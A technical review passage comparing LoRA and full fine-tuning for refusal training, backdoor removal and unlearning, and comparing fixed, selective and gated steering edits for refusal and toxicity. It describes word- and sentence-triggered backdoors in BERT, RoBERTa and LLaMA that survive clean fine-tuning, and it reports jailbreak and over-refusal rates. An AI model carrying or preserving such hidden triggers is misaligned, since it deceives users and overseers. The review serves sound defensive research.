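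When the paper varied the rank of LoRA on the same model, rank 1 gave the best trade-off between safety and reasoning on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. This establishes that rank 1 is enough for this kind of refusal. It is weaker evidence that higher ranks do more harm, because LoRA multiplies its update by α/r, where r is the rank and α is a setting. The paper reports only one value for α, 16. If α was 16 at every rank, the multiplier fell from 16 at rank 1 to 4 at rank 4, so the comparison changed scale as well as rank.

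The place of the edit mattered too, even at rank 1:

- **Modules.** Changing the attention layers as well as the MLPs brought no clear benefit. Within the MLP, changing only the "up" matrix, one of the two that read the hidden state, worked as well as changing all three matrices, and better on coding. Changing only the "down" matrix, which writes the result back, gave a noticeably worse trade-off.
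- **Layers.** The 14B model has 48 layers. Changing only layers 17 to 32 was about as good as changing them all on AIME and GPQA and slightly worse on coding. Layers 5 to 20 and layers 25 to 40 both gave worse trade-offs.

These comparisons hold the rank at 1 and still produce different amounts of damage, so some of the damage comes from location.

The researchers also tried to reduce damage by taking a finished rank-4 update and projecting out the 64 strongest directions of each original weight matrix, on both the input and output sides. This made the model less safe until they scaled up the remaining update by up to a quarter. The resulting model scored higher than plain LoRA on AIME and GPQA, slightly higher on one coding benchmark and slightly lower on the other.

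### Why extra rank could cause forgetting

To explain their results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyze a model consisting of a single matrix W. The model performs a base task (reasoning) perfectly before it is trained on a second task (safety). The inputs for the two tasks lie mainly in orthogonal subspaces. Each task's inputs also contain faint noise in all directions outside that task's subspace, and the correct output does not depend on this noise. They set the scale so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C on either task.

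Their first theorem concerns full fine-tuning. The safety data contain a little noise along the reasoning directions, and the correct response to that noise is zero, so the weights that best fit the data are zero in those directions. Full fine-tuning eventually reaches these weights. The loss on reasoning is then at least C, and the model does no better at reasoning than one that always outputs zero.

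In this model, the damage to reasoning builds up much more slowly than the safety edit is learned. Suppose the safety signal has strength 1, the noise has strength 0.01 and the step size is 0.25. Each step of gradient descent then halves the error in the safety weights but shrinks the reasoning weights by only 0.005%. After 20 steps, the safety error is about a millionth of what it was, and the reasoning weights still have 99.9% of their original size. The reasoning weights fall to 37% of their original size only after 20,000 steps. Stopping early would therefore prevent the damage in this model without any limit on rank.

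Under the second theorem, if the change needed for safety has stable rank k, an update of rank r leaves a safety loss of at least C(1 − r/k). For example, if the required change had a stable rank of 10, a rank-2 update would leave a loss of at least 80% of C.

The third theorem covers too much rank. Suppose an exact fit to the safety task needs rank q and the editor allows a higher rank r. Under a condition on the noise, training spends q ranks on safety. It spends the r − q left over on deleting the strongest components of the reasoning map, because this reduces the error that noise causes. The resulting loss on reasoning is at most

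C · (r − q) / (stable rank of the reasoning map)

plus a term that vanishes as the noise does. If safety needs rank 1, the editor uses rank 5 and the reasoning map has a stable rank of 100, the four spare ranks cost at most 4% of C. If instead the reasoning map has singular values 3, 2 and 1, a single spare rank deletes the largest one and costs 9/14 of C, or 64%. Like the first theorem, this one describes training that has fully converged.

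In simulations with a safety task of stable rank 1.2, no LoRA rank gave a low loss on both the safety task and the base task when the base task's stable rank was also 1.2. A few LoRA ranks did when the base task's stable rank was 15.5, and a wide range did when it was 118.5.

### A case where LoRA failed

The theory suggests LoRA should do worse when the retained ability is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small model without reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. They measured retained ability with three language-understanding benchmarks. LoRA no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and retained ability. They attribute this to instruction following having a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning.

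That explanation is plausible but unproven, since they didn't measure the dimension of either ability. The model was also much smaller than the others, and the benchmarks were different. The explanation has a further problem if the update had their default rank of 1. The formula then predicts no damage, however simple the retained ability, because a rank-1 update has no rank to spare. Rank-1 changes in many layers could add up to a higher-rank change in the whole network, but the same would be true of the reasoning models.

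### Backdoors that survive clean training

A backdoor is a planted behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (Luong and Chen, 2026) studies models that classify short texts and give any text containing the trigger the label the attacker chose. The person who later fine-tunes the model doesn't know the trigger and has only clean training data. Earlier work found that full fine-tuning on such data weakens backdoors more than LoRA does, and usually attributed the difference to LoRA's low rank.

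Luong and Chen studied three language models: BERT, RoBERTa and the much larger LLaMA. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and of customer reviews, and to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Some triggers were a single rare word and others were a whole sentence. Before fine-tuning, every backdoor worked on more than 95% of triggered texts. The table gives this percentage after fine-tuning. RoRA is their modified version of LoRA, explained below.

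| Model, task and trigger | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews, word | 77.6 | 99.7 | 7.5 |
| BERT, customer reviews, sentence | 27.7 | 84.2 | 1.5 |
| BERT, grammar, sentence | 100 | 100 | 60.1 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews, word | 13.8 | 99.7 | 6.5 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews, sentence | 9.4 | 87.1 | 17.1 |
| RoBERTa, grammar, word | 99.9 | 100 | 5.7 |
| RoBERTa, grammar, sentence | 98.3 | 99.8 | 74.9 |
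| LLaMA, film reviews, word | 33.7 | 100 | 2.3 |
| LLaMA, customer reviews, word | 99.6 | 100 | 4.4 |
| LLaMA, grammar, word | 100 | 100 | 30.2 |

LoRA left the backdoor working on at least 84% of triggered texts in all 18 combinations of model, task and trigger. Full fine-tuning brought the rate below 50% in eight combinations but left it above 90% in another eight, including every grammar test, so full rank does not guarantee that a backdoor is removed.

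These figures aren't strictly comparable. Luong and Chen took the results for full fine-tuning and plain LoRA from an earlier paper, but for RoRA they report the best of several runs of their own. That could exaggerate RoRA's advantage, although luck is unlikely to explain a fall from 99.7% to 7.5%.

### How large the update must be

Luong and Chen derive a condition for removing a backdoor from a linear classifier with weights W. LoRA adds sΔ to W, where s is the multiplier α/r. The classifier gives each label a score, and the correct label wins over the attacker's label if its score is higher. Let c be a vector with 1 in the place of the correct label, −1 in the place of the attacker's label and 0 elsewhere. The correct label's lead on an input x is then

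cᵀ(W + sΔ)x

All inputs have length one. Write σ_W and σ_Δ for the largest singular values of W and Δ, and |c| for the length of c. Three numbers describe the situation:

- ρ_b is the strength of the backdoor. On the triggered text x′, the original weights give the correct label a lead of −ρ_b|c|σ_W.
- ρ_c is how much the update helps on the clean text x, where it adds at least ρ_c|c|σ_Δ to the lead before scaling.
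- ρ_t is how much the trigger can interfere with that help. Replacing x with x′ changes the update's contribution by at most ρ_t|c|σ_Δ.

On the triggered text, the update therefore adds at least s(ρ_c − ρ_t)|c|σ_Δ. The total lead is at least

|c| · (s(ρ_c − ρ_t)σ_Δ − ρ_bσ_W)

and, provided ρ_c is larger than ρ_t, this is positive whenever

s > (ρ_b / (ρ_c − ρ_t)) · (σ_W / σ_Δ)

(The published version defines ρ_b as a minimum strength for the backdoor, but the proof needs a maximum. Taking ρ_b as the exact strength satisfies both.)

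If σ_W = 20, σ_Δ = 1, ρ_b = 0.3, ρ_c = 0.5 and ρ_t = 0.2, the threshold is s = 20. Luong and Chen trained BERT with α = 16 and rank 8, so s was only 2, a tenth of the threshold. Better alignment lowers the threshold, for example to 10 when ρ_c = 0.7 and ρ_t = 0.1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller update may also succeed.

Rank doesn't appear in the formula, but this alone doesn't show that rank is unimportant. A linear classifier with two labels has only two rows of weights, so any change to it has rank 2 or less, and rank-8 LoRA can make any change that full fine-tuning can. The limits of low rank could only show up in the larger matrices deeper in a real model.

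A better test of the size explanation is to multiply a trained LoRA update by a larger number, which leaves its rank and direction unchanged. Luong and Chen did this with LLaMA on film reviews. The backdoor kept working at small and moderate multipliers and then failed abruptly, as the formula suggests. The low-rank update could therefore suppress the backdoor, but at a multiplier of 128 it also caused collateral damage by lowering accuracy on clean text.

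RoRA is designed to improve the direction of the update and then its size. During training, it randomly switches off a tenth of the original weights, so the update has to learn more of the task. It also penalizes overlap between the update and the directions the original weights use. After training, it enlarges the update in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the original weights.

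On RoBERTa with film reviews and the word trigger, switching off weights alone reduced the backdoor's success rate from 99.7% to 10.3%, and the overlap penalty alone reduced it to 13.4%. With the sentence trigger, the success rate was 65.7% after switching off weights alone, 93.8% with the overlap penalty alone, and 17.1% with the full method. LoRA and RoRA both make low-rank updates, so most of LoRA's failure here came from training that didn't find a good low-rank update, rather than from the low-rank form itself.

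RoRA worked on RoBERTa at a range of ranks, though removal was slightly weaker at rank 64. The researchers varied the rank only for RoRA, so it is unclear whether a higher rank would have helped plain LoRA. But three other low-rank methods left the word-triggered backdoor in BERT working on 35% to 56% of film reviews, compared with 77.6% after full fine-tuning, though they did badly in most other tests.

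RoRA did poorly on grammar with a sentence trigger, where the backdoor still worked on 60.1% of texts in BERT and 74.9% in RoBERTa. RoBERTa's accuracy on clean sentences was 79.4% with RoRA, against 85.7% with full fine-tuning. A large, well-trained low-rank update can therefore miss a target that never appears in its training data.

### Rank in unlearning experiments

Unlearning studies train on the target itself, usually a set of facts or texts that the model should no longer reproduce. *LUNE* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA to train 7-billion-parameter models to give false answers to questions about the target facts, such as naming Lyon as the capital of France. The researchers tested ranks of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 on four datasets. Removal and retained performance both improved up to rank 16 and then leveled off. Ranks 2 and 4 removed less and retained slightly less.

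Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating rank. The researchers set α equal to r, so the multiplier α/r stayed at 1, and they kept the data and training loss the same. But a higher rank also adds trainable parameters and, at the same learning rate, probably produces a larger update because it sums more components. Low ranks might have done better with a higher learning rate.

The same paper compares LoRA with full fine-tuning in two ways, with opposite results. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of target questions on which the model no longer gave the original answer, followed by the percentage of general performance it retained. The "earlier recipe" also trains only on false answers but lacks some of LUNE's refinements.

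| Dataset | Earlier recipe, full fine-tuning | Earlier recipe, LoRA | LUNE, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDU-RELAT (invented family relations) | 91.6 / 92.2 | 89.3 / 91.1 | 91.2 / 95.1 |
| RWKU (real-world facts) | 85.0 / 89.5 | 83.7 / 88.6 | 88.5 / 93.7 |
| KnowUnDo (private facts) | 88.9 / 93.1 | 87.4 / 92.0 | 91.8 / 95.6 |
| TOFU (invented authors) | 85.7 / 91.2 | 84.2 / 90.3 | 89.0 / 94.4 |

LUNE retains more than the earlier recipe with full fine-tuning on every dataset. This advantage must come from something other than low rank, because LoRA is one to two points worse than full fine-tuning on both measures when the recipe stays the same. LUNE attributes the advantage to its choice of layers, tuning of the rank, early stopping and more varied training examples.

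The choice of training examples had a much larger effect than the form of the update. On real-world facts, removal was 88.5% with clear contradictions, 78.0% with hedged statements and 65.3% with loosely related statements. General performance was also best with clear contradictions. Poor data reduced removal by up to 23 points, while switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA reduced it by one or two.

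*Recover-to-Forget* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, varied LoRA's rank from 2 to 16, and removal again improved with rank. The method uses LoRA's gradients to estimate the gradient for the whole model, and a higher rank gives it more information for that estimate. It then changes all the weights instead of applying the low-rank update, so the experiment doesn't test low-rank edits.

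The baselines in Recover-to-Forget include both full-gradient and LoRA edits. On real-world facts, the full-gradient edit removed 84.7% of the targets and retained 91.1% of general performance. LoRA trained on one wording of each question removed 68.2% and retained 95.3%. With several paraphrases, it removed 74.9% and retained 94.8%. LoRA thus removed less and did less damage, possibly just because its edit was weaker. On generic prompts, the single-wording LoRA edit changed the model's outputs about a third as much as the full-gradient edit did. Recover-to-Forget's own method, which changes all the weights, removed 89.3% and retained 95.7%, so changing all the weights need not cause more damage than LoRA.

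### The training loss can reverse the ranking

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) compares LoRA and full fine-tuning, with several training losses, for making Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels and a collection of BBC news articles. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the target text less likely. Negative preference optimization (NPO) does the same, but its updates shrink as the text becomes unlikely. Each method also needs a second loss term to protect the text the model should retain. The "stay close" term penalizes changes in the model's predictions on that text, and the "keep training" term continues ordinary training on it.

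Each cell below gives the model's score on questions about the target, where lower is better, followed by its score on questions about retained material. Before unlearning, the scores were 47.1 / 69.6 for the novels and 63.7 / 55.2 for the news.

| Target and training loss | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Novels, gradient ascent, stay close | 34.6 / 62.1 | 0.0 / 62.2 |
| Novels, NPO, stay close | 31.2 / 60.3 | 26.5 / 41.8 |
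| News, gradient ascent, stay close | 63.1 / 52.1 | 60.1 / 52.3 |
| News, NPO, keep training | 52.1 / 48.9 | 59.5 / 48.6 |

In the first row, LoRA removed all measured knowledge of the novels and damaged retained knowledge as much as full fine-tuning did. In the last row, full fine-tuning removed more than LoRA with nearly equal damage. With NPO on the novels, LoRA removed slightly more than full fine-tuning but lost 18 more points of retained knowledge. Neither form is consistently better, even with the same model and training loss. Abitante and colleagues chose LoRA's rank, learning rate, multiplier and number of passes together from a grid of options, so the results don't isolate the effect of rank.

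Their main interest was quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. If the stored values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.32 becomes 0.3. If unlearning changes the weight to 0.33, it still rounds to 0.3, but if unlearning changes it to 0.37, it rounds to 0.4. They argue that full fine-tuning spreads many tiny changes across the weights, which rounding erases, while LoRA makes fewer but larger changes.

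Quantizing to four bits hurt retained knowledge less after LoRA than after full fine-tuning in most of the tests. With NPO and continued training on the novels, for example, the score after quantization was 58.1 for LoRA and 50.2 for full fine-tuning. The evidence that quantization brings back forgotten knowledge is weaker. In seven of the eight full fine-tuning tests that protected retained text, quantization lowered the score on target questions along with the other scores.

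Some unlearning losses fail because their gradients don't shrink as the model forgets. *Stable Forgetting* (Garg, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) analyzes gradient ascent on cross-entropy, the usual loss for training language models. The gradient of this loss with respect to the token scores is p − e, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and e has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. In ordinary training, p approaches e and the gradient shrinks toward zero. Gradient ascent instead moves p toward some other token, so the gradient's length approaches √2 and the scores keep growing, which can make the weights grow without limit.

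They tested unlearning on invented authors with Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the target data, so higher is better. Rank-4 LoRA with gradient ascent on the target data and ordinary training on retained data had a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁵, and model utility fell from 0.52 to 0.28. Rank-4 LoRA with a loss that makes the model uncertain about the target answers had a forget quality of 0.79 and kept utility at 0.52. The result therefore depended heavily on the loss, even at the same rank.

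Garg and colleagues improved the gradient-ascent version by passing every entry of the LoRA update through a sine function, which raised forget quality to 0.94 with no loss of utility. The sine function limits how large each entry can become, and it also turns a low-rank update into a high-rank one without adding parameters. Because the rank and the size limit change together, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

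### Why the two main results differ

The results on refusal and on backdoors are less contradictory than they look. In both, models lost more of what the training data left out under full fine-tuning, while LoRA preserved it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on refusals, which left out the reasoning they wanted to keep, and Luong and Chen trained on clean text, which left out the backdoor they wanted to remove.

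The linear model above describes the two cases equally well if we replace the reasoning weights with the backdoor's weights. Clean text barely uses those weights, so training shrinks them slowly. If clean text didn't use the backdoor's directions at all, the gradient along them would be zero, and full fine-tuning would never remove the backdoor unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrank its weights. This could explain why full fine-tuning failed on every grammar test, although Luong and Chen didn't examine the cause.

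Rank 1 was enough for refusal, while unlearning facts improved up to rank 16, probably because unlearning facts requires a change in more dimensions. A refusal is much the same response to every harmful request, so one direction per layer can produce much of the change. The datasets for LUNE contained 4,000 to 13,000 examples, and the model had to learn different false answers for different facts. In such a case, too low a rank itself makes the result worse, although the data and the training loss made a larger difference in these experiments.

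Size is the hardest factor to compare, because "large" can mean several things. Suppose two updates to a matrix of width 4,096 change every weight by the same amount ε, one with random signs and the other in a rank-one pattern. The random update stretches no input by more than about 128ε, while the rank-one update stretches inputs along its main direction by 4,096ε, which is 32 times as much. LoRA's changes can therefore be large enough to survive rounding in Abitante and colleagues' study, which considers the change to each weight. They can also be too small to overcome a backdoor in Luong and Chen's study, which considers the update's largest singular value relative to that of the original weights.

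The learning rate also affects the size of an update, and it may have contributed to the safety tax that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured. They used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ for both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Abitante and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ or more for LoRA, and they describe 10⁻⁵ or less as typical for unlearning with full fine-tuning. By those standards, Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rate was low for LoRA and high for full fine-tuning. Training to refuse is a different task from unlearning and may call for different rates, but a lower rate for full fine-tuning might have reduced the safety tax without restricting the rank.

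## Experiments comparing a fixed steering vector with selective edits

Comparing trained updates is hard because form, size and learning rate tend to change together. Steering allows a cleaner test because a researcher can compute one vector and apply it in several ways.

*AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) computes a steering vector r for refusal in the usual way, by taking the average last-token hidden state on prompts the model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts it answers. If these averages were (3, 1) and (1, 2), r would be (2, −1). A fixed edit adds λr to the hidden state on every prompt, where λ is the strength. This makes the model refuse harmful requests more often, but it pushes a harmless question about wrapping a present toward refusal just as strongly.

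Most of the alternatives still push along r and differ only in how hard they push:

h′ = h + a(h)·r

For a fixed vector, a(h) is the constant λ. In a selective edit, a(h) depends on the hidden state and is ideally large for harmful requests and zero for everything else. An editor can also look for a direction that does less damage than r.

### A less disruptive direction

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* looks for such a direction with a method called COAST. If an edit adds δ to the hidden state, a retained feature with direction f changes by fᵀδ. The paper defines collateral damage as the average of the squared changes over all retained features, which equals

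δᵀΣδ

where Σ is the average of ffᵀ. Nobody has a full list of a model's features, so the researchers use the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text instead. This average is the second moment of the hidden states, and it makes heavily used directions expensive to disturb.

Suppose the edit must move the hidden state by c along the target direction d, which has length one, so that dᵀδ = c. At the minimum, the gradient of the damage, 2Σδ, must be a multiple of d, so δ must be a multiple of Σ⁻¹d. Scaling it to meet the requirement gives

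δ = c · Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

with damage c²/(dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

Suppose the state has two uncorrelated dimensions, with a second moment of 9 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Take d = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 1. Plain steering adds d and does 9 × 0.36 + 1 × 0.64 = 3.88 units of damage. The weighted solution, about (0.10, 1.18), is a longer vector but does only 1.47 units of damage. It moves the state just as far along d, but with little movement along the first axis, where the second moment is larger.

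If the retained features are spread evenly across all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and the formula reduces to plain steering. Plain steering also protects best against the worst case when the editor knows only that the other features are perpendicular to d.

COAST also requires the hidden state to keep its length, so it rotates the state instead of shifting it. This constrained problem generally has no closed-form solution. COAST starts from an unweighted rotation, called Slerp, and improves it with a single gradient step.

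The experiments covered four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and six short benchmarks. At the same level of steering success, COAST was up to 20% more accurate than a fixed vector. But its average accuracy differed from Slerp's by less than 0.4 points on every model, and Slerp was slightly ahead on two of them. Each benchmark has only 100 questions, so differences this small are weak evidence that either method is more accurate.

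The weighting therefore explains little of the gain over the fixed vector. Both rotations also scale the push to the size of the hidden state's component along d, so they leave a state with no such component unchanged, while a fixed vector shifts every state. This difference in form, or the preserved length, probably produced most of the gain, although one gradient step may not be enough to show what weighting can do. The tests also steered the models away from refusing, which is the opposite of what a safety edit does.

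The researchers report a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their weighted damage measure and accuracy on each benchmark. However, their data points span many steering strengths, and stronger steering lowers accuracy while raising almost any measure of disturbance. So the correlation doesn't show that the weighted measure predicts lost accuracy better than the plain length of δ.

### One vector spread over heads and neurons

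*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turns steering vectors into permanent weight changes. An attention layer has several parallel heads, and an MLP has thousands of neurons. Each head or neuron multiplies its input x by a matrix W and adds the result to the hidden state. Steer2Edit changes W to W + λvkᵀ, where v is the layer's steering vector, scaled to length one.

Writing only along v leaves every perpendicular direction of the output unchanged. The researchers point k in the direction of Wᵀv, so that the edit acts most on inputs where the component already contributes most along v. With k scaled to length one, the edit multiplies that contribution by a constant:

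vᵀ(W + λvkᵀ)x = (1 + λ/‖Wᵀv‖) · vᵀWx

To set λ for each component, they compute g, the cosine between v and the component's output for an average input. Then

λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

where ρ and α are settings. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, components with |g| below 0.16 stay unedited. A head with g = 0.2 gets λ = 1. A head with g = −0.18, which works against refusal on average, gets λ = −0.5, which weakens its effect.

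All the heads in a layer share the same v, so their edits add up to one rank-one change to that layer's attention output matrix. The same is true of the neurons in an MLP. The main steering baseline adds the same vectors to the same outputs, but the two methods differ in how much they add and in whether that amount varies with the input.

At matched task performance, Steer2Edit outperformed the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on refusing jailbreaks, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening chains of thought. The researchers also measured over-refusal on Llama-2-7B with about 1,000 harmless requests that safety-trained models often refuse:

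| Edit | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 60.1% |
| Fixed vectors, strength 0.5 | 60.5% | 65.8% |
| Fixed vectors, strength 1.5 | 80.1% | 76.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.1% | 66.4% |

When over-refusal was about 66%, the model refused 28 percentage points more jailbreaks with Steer2Edit than with fixed vectors. Steer2Edit still reduced average accuracy on mathematics, coding and commonsense questions from 35.5% to 28.0%, and from 51.8% to 35.7% on the 70-billion-parameter version of the model. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also accepts images, accuracy hardly changed. It was 76.0% with either method, but the model refused 98.2% of jailbreaks with Steer2Edit and 85.4% with fixed vectors.

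The methods in these comparisons differ in more than functional form. Steer2Edit chooses which components to edit, and Sun and colleagues searched over three settings for it but only one strength for the fixed vectors. They also tested ITI, which adds fixed vectors to selected heads only. At about the same accuracy, Llama-2-7B refused 70.5% of jailbreaks with ITI and 88.2% with Steer2Edit. The researchers point out that this comparison doesn't isolate form either, because each method selects its own components.

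One of their ablations comes closer by replacing k with the component's average input. Both versions are rank-one edits, but the replacement makes the push depend much less on the particular input. On Llama-2-7B, refusal stayed at 88%, but accuracy fell from 28.0% to 21.8%. On Mistral-7B, refusal rose from 73% to 77% and accuracy fell from 40.2% to 34.0%. Making the size of the push depend on the right feature of the input therefore seems to preserve about six points of accuracy.

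Choosing which components to edit mattered far more. When the researchers edited every component instead of a selected few, Llama-2-7B refused almost no jailbreaks and its accuracy fell to 6.3%. This edit was also rank one in each matrix, but it changed many more weights in total.

Sun and colleagues also used the same examples to train a rank-1 LoRA, which produced almost no change. The LoRA covered the matrices that Steer2Edit changes, so it could have represented the same edit. The small training set is probably why training did not find an effective edit, since rank-1 LoRA did teach refusal in Xue and Mirzasoleiman's experiments.

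### A linear push that vanishes on harmless prompts

Sheng and colleagues let the push depend on the hidden state through a matrix:

h′ = h + λΔh

They want Δh to be zero for harmless prompts and r for harmful ones. To meet the first goal, they restrict Δ to the null space of hidden states recorded on harmless prompts, again including directions that those states barely use. They then fit Δ to the second goal by regularized least squares, which has a closed-form solution.

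The method looks as if it has a whole matrix to learn, but every harmful prompt has the same target r, so the solution always has the form Δ = rwᵀ. The edit becomes

h′ = h + λ(wᵀh)·r

and the data determine only w. A harmful prompt with wᵀh = 1 gets the full push, and a harmless one with wᵀh = 0.1 gets a tenth of it. This is a rank-one linear edit with no threshold or other nonlinearity.

Sheng and colleagues tested the same r as a fixed vector on seven kinds of jailbreak and on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. Utility in the table is the average of four scores on XSTest, general instructions and two sets of mathematics problems.

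| Model and edit | Jailbreaks resisted | XSTest questions answered | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 48.0% | 92.4% | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixed vector | 100% | 4.0% | 29.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 20.6% | 97.2% | 77.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed vector | 100% | 71.6% | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 75.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 24.7% | 82.0% | 63.8 |
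| Gemma-2-9B, fixed vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 62.4 |

Both edits push in the same direction, so comparing them is close to a test of form alone. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the fixed vector is strong enough to stop nearly every jailbreak, and a weaker one would do less damage. According to the trade-off that Wolf and colleagues derived, the damage to unrelated abilities should fall faster than the benefit as the strength decreases.

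Better-chosen fixed changes recovered much of the loss. Surgical, a method that subtracts the part of the vector associated with false refusals, resisted 82.8% of jailbreaks on Llama and answered 62.0% of the XSTest questions. Jailbreak Antidote, which refines the vector in another way, resisted 76.9% and answered 84.8%. AlphaSteer did better than either method on both measures, on both Llama and Qwen. Some of the fixed vector's damage therefore came from a poor choice of vector, but these results suggest that some came from the fixed form itself. Moving from a constant change to a linear one, the smallest step up in form, removed most of the remaining damage.

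AlphaSteer also uses harmless prompts to find w, so it differs from the fixed vector in the information it uses as well as in its form. Its selective edit can fail on a harmful request when wᵀh is too small. On Llama, it resisted only 63% of attacks that disguise the request with a cipher, while the fixed vector resisted all of them.

As shown earlier, a linear edit shouldn't be able to single out a harmful combination of harmless topics unless the model has already computed that the combination is harmful. AlphaSteer's success suggests that these models have often computed this by the layers it edits.

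A null-space constraint was much less effective when Sun and colleagues applied AlphaEdit, the fact-editing method, to refusal. On Llama-2-7B, the share of jailbreaks refused rose only from 49.9% to 50.3%. They suggest that the constraint is too restrictive, but AlphaSteer uses the same kind of constraint. The more likely cause is that Sun and colleagues edited the MLP in only one layer.

### Adding a gate to the same edit

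A gate makes the amount a nonlinear function of the hidden state. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add one to existing steering methods. If T(h) is the steered hidden state, their method, DSAS, outputs

h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

where g(h) is between 0 and 1. For a fixed vector, this simplifies to h + g(h)λr. The gate is a logistic regression at each layer, which estimates the probability that a token comes from toxic text. The researchers train it on 32 toxic sentences and 32 neutral ones.

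Every method had to stay within the same damage limits, with perplexity on Wikipedia rising by at most 5% and accuracy on the MMLU exam falling by at most 3%. The table shows how much of the generated text was toxic at each method's best strength within those limits. Conditional activation steering (CAST) is an earlier gated method that switches steering fully on or off.

| Model | No edit | Fixed vector | Fixed vector with DSAS gate | AlphaSteer | CAST |
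|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.5% | 13.7% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% | 6.9% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4% | 14.2% | 9.8% | 16.3% | 11.1% |

This is the cleanest comparison because only the gate changes and the steering map stays the same. DSAS also reduced toxicity for two other steering methods on all three models. The fixed vector's form therefore left toxicity 1 to 5 points higher here at a similar level of damage.

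AlphaSteer did worse than the fixed vector on two of the three models. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that it overfits when data are scarce. With so few sentences, it may also be hard to identify the directions that activations on harmless text don't occupy.

In their banana example, the gate limited which prompts the steering vector damaged, but it did not make the steering less crude where it applied. They steered a model away from bananas, as a harmless stand-in for toxic content. Given the opening of a fairy tale, the model wrote about programming with the fixed vector but continued the story with the gated one. On a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, the model with the gated vector wrote nonsense about files.

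### When the gate is wrong

A gated edit can do as much damage as a fixed vector on any harmless prompt that opens the gate. CAST compares the hidden state with a stored direction and adds the refusal vector if the similarity passes a threshold. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found that on Llama-3.1-8B this threshold classed many mathematics problems as harmful. They compared several selective methods:

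| Method | Llama: harmful requests refused | Llama: XSTest answered | Llama: mathematics correct | Qwen: XSTest answered | Qwen: mathematics correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 93.6% | 74.6% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| CAST | 97.9% | 87.6% | 0.4% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 96.2% | 94.4% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 99.6% | 78.8% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 92.3% | 93.6% | 74.3% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

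The harmful requests come from AdvBench, and the mathematics problems are at grade-school level. AdaSteer varies the strength of steering instead of switching it on or off, and SafeSwitch uses a probe that predicts unsafe responses. CAST almost eliminated correct answers in mathematics, the worst failure in the table. A test for over-refusal alone would have missed this, because CAST still answered most of the XSTest questions, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones. SafeSwitch preserved mathematical accuracy but refused many more of the XSTest questions.

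Sheng and colleagues also measured 0% in mathematics with CAST on all three of their models. Both groups were testing CAST as a competitor to their own method and may not have tuned it well. In Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' toxicity tests, where every method had to stay within the damage budget, CAST kept MMLU accuracy close to the original. The collapse therefore comes from a poorly placed threshold rather than from using a gate.

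The gate in ALTSTEER measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the refusal vector, averaged over all L layers:

s = (1/L) · Σ cos(h_l, r_l)

The gate opens if s is positive. Kwon and colleagues compute each r_l by contrasting harmful prompts the model refuses with harmful prompts it answers, so that the vector doesn't just mark harmful topics. On Llama, the gate opened for 76.5% of harmful requests, and 95.9% of the requests that opened it were harmful.

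The second figure depends on the share of requests that are harmful. In the test that share was about 39%, which implies that the gate opened on about 2% of the harmless requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, the same gate would open on about 28 harmless requests for every harmful one it caught. Even a small error rate could then cause most of the collateral damage.

The choice of layers also matters. On Qwen, a gate that used only the layer being steered opened for every request in the test, so it had the same effect as no gate. Averaging over all layers raised the share of correct decisions from 39.4% to 92.0% without changing the gate's mathematical form.

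ALTSTEER preserves harmless behavior partly because it has a narrower aim, which is to make refusals more helpful. It adds a second vector that promotes explanations and safe alternatives. During an answer, the steering toward refusal weakens and the steering toward alternatives strengthens. ALTSTEER refused slightly fewer harmful requests than the unedited Llama did. Its gate opens when the model is already likely to refuse, so it is poorly suited to catching jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal.

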